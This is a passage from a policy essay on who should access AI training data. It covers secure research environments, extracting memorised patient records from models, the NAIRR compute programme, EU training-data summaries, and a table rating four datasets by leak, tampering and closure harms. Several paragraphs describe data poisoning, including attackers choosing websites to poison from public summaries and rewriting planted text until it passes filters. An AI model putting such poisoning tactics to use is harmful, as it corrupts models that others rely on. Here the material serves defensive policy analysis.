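- **Safe outputs:** Could the results reveal anything about a particular person?

AI makes it much harder to check whether research results could identify a patient. Staff can check a table of average survival times in a few minutes by looking for groups that are too small. A trained model may have memorised parts of individual records, and nobody can find them by reading its billions of numbers. The operator can try to extract records from the model before releasing it, or keep the model inside the secure environment and let outsiders send it questions. Both take time, and neither removes the risk completely.

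The Five Safes also mainly protect confidentiality, so an environment could pass all five checks and still hold poisoned records. The operator should sign the original data and log every change, as the security agencies advise.

Researchers also need computing power, which the **National AI Research Resource** (NAIRR) provides. The US National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* says that 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors support it, and that it serves students, start-ups and small businesses as well as academics. The Energy Department and NIH lead a secure track for sensitive data, with protected data stores and computers, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. OpenMined, which builds privacy software and is a partner in the scheme, reports in *One Year In* that Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the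 track to develop models that automate cancer reports, work that health-privacy law would otherwise make difficult. OpenMined also reports that researchers still struggle to find suitable data, and that institutions have no standard way to manage sensitive information.

Columbia tells applicants that results from earlier work on similar machines can strengthen a request. Considering such results helps reviewers avoid wasting scarce chips, but it favours groups that already have access to chips.

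The resource is growing. In September 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reported plans for a new centre to widen access to computing. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run it, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). A separate $100 million programme will begin with ten regional hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). NSF expects the hubs to work in partnership with state and local governments.

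These sums are small by AI industry standards. The frontier training run in the earlier example used 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $138 million, more than the entire hubs programme. Public computing can support research on poisoning, privacy and smaller models, but academics who want to study the largest models will still depend on the companies that own them.

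**Public summaries** describe training data without releasing it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish one. The European Commission's 2025 template asks for the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, though small companies can give a shorter list. Someone who discovers a poisoned website could use the summaries to see which developers to warn, but an attacker could also use them to choose which websites to poison. The summaries are still worth having, because anyone can guess many of the largest sources without them. However, they don't let outsiders check the data for errors.

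### Sorting four datasets

A government or company could choose among these arrangements by asking how much harm a leak would do, how much harm tampering would do, and what people would lose if the data were closed. The risk of harm from a leak is a reason to limit who can read the data. The risk of harm from tampering is a reason to limit who can edit it and to publish hashes and signatures, which work as well on open data as on secret data. The more people would lose if the data were closed, the more it is worth spending on controlled access. The ratings below are judgements, and other people might reasonably change some of them.

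| Dataset | Harm if leaked | Harm if altered | Loss if closed | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Low | High | High | Open, with signed snapshots |
| Hospital records | High | High | High | Secure research environment |
| Expert-made environments | Medium | High | Medium | Seller's servers, with older ones published |
| Military imagery | High | High | Low outside government, high within it | Closed to the public, shared among cleared users |

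Rivals already have public web text, so keeping it secret would mainly hurt students and small developers. Protection for this text should focus on preventing tampering. A developer may still have good reason to keep its data filters secret, because an attacker who can test planted text against the real filters can keep rewriting the text until it gets through.

**Hospital records** score high in every column. Patients can't replace a stolen genome or diagnosis the way they can a password, and a model trained on altered records could miss a disease. Locking the records away would also do harm, since LeCun told the senators that better access to data could greatly improve medical research. A secure environment is expensive but worth the money here, because neither publishing the records nor closing them off completely is acceptable. Hospitals should also have doctors check a sample of the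 records for errors.

**Expert-made environments** are harder to rate because they vary. A leaked simulation of an accounts department would cost its owner money and save a competitor some work. A leaked environment that trains an agent to break into computer networks could be dangerous, and belongs in the same category as military imagery. An altered verifier could ruin a training run in either kind of environment.

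The Defense Department's test for satellites is useful here because it covers both an item's military importance and whether anyone else can supply it. Chinese suppliers are improving, so any restriction should have a review date. Publishing training environments that developers no longer use would let researchers look for faulty grading while helping competitors less than publishing current ones would.

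**Military imagery** can reveal what a country's sensors can detect and which places it is watching. Altered images could cause mistakes like the one in Jensen's school-bus example. Few people outside government need the most sensitive images. But if each government office restricted access to its own, that would cause the data shortage Jensen complained of, so cleared analysts in different agencies should be able to work on the same collection.

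Such pictures also become less sensitive over time. In 1995 the US government released more than 860,000 photographs that its spy satellites took between 1960 and 1972, and archaeologists have since used them to find ancient roads and settlements.
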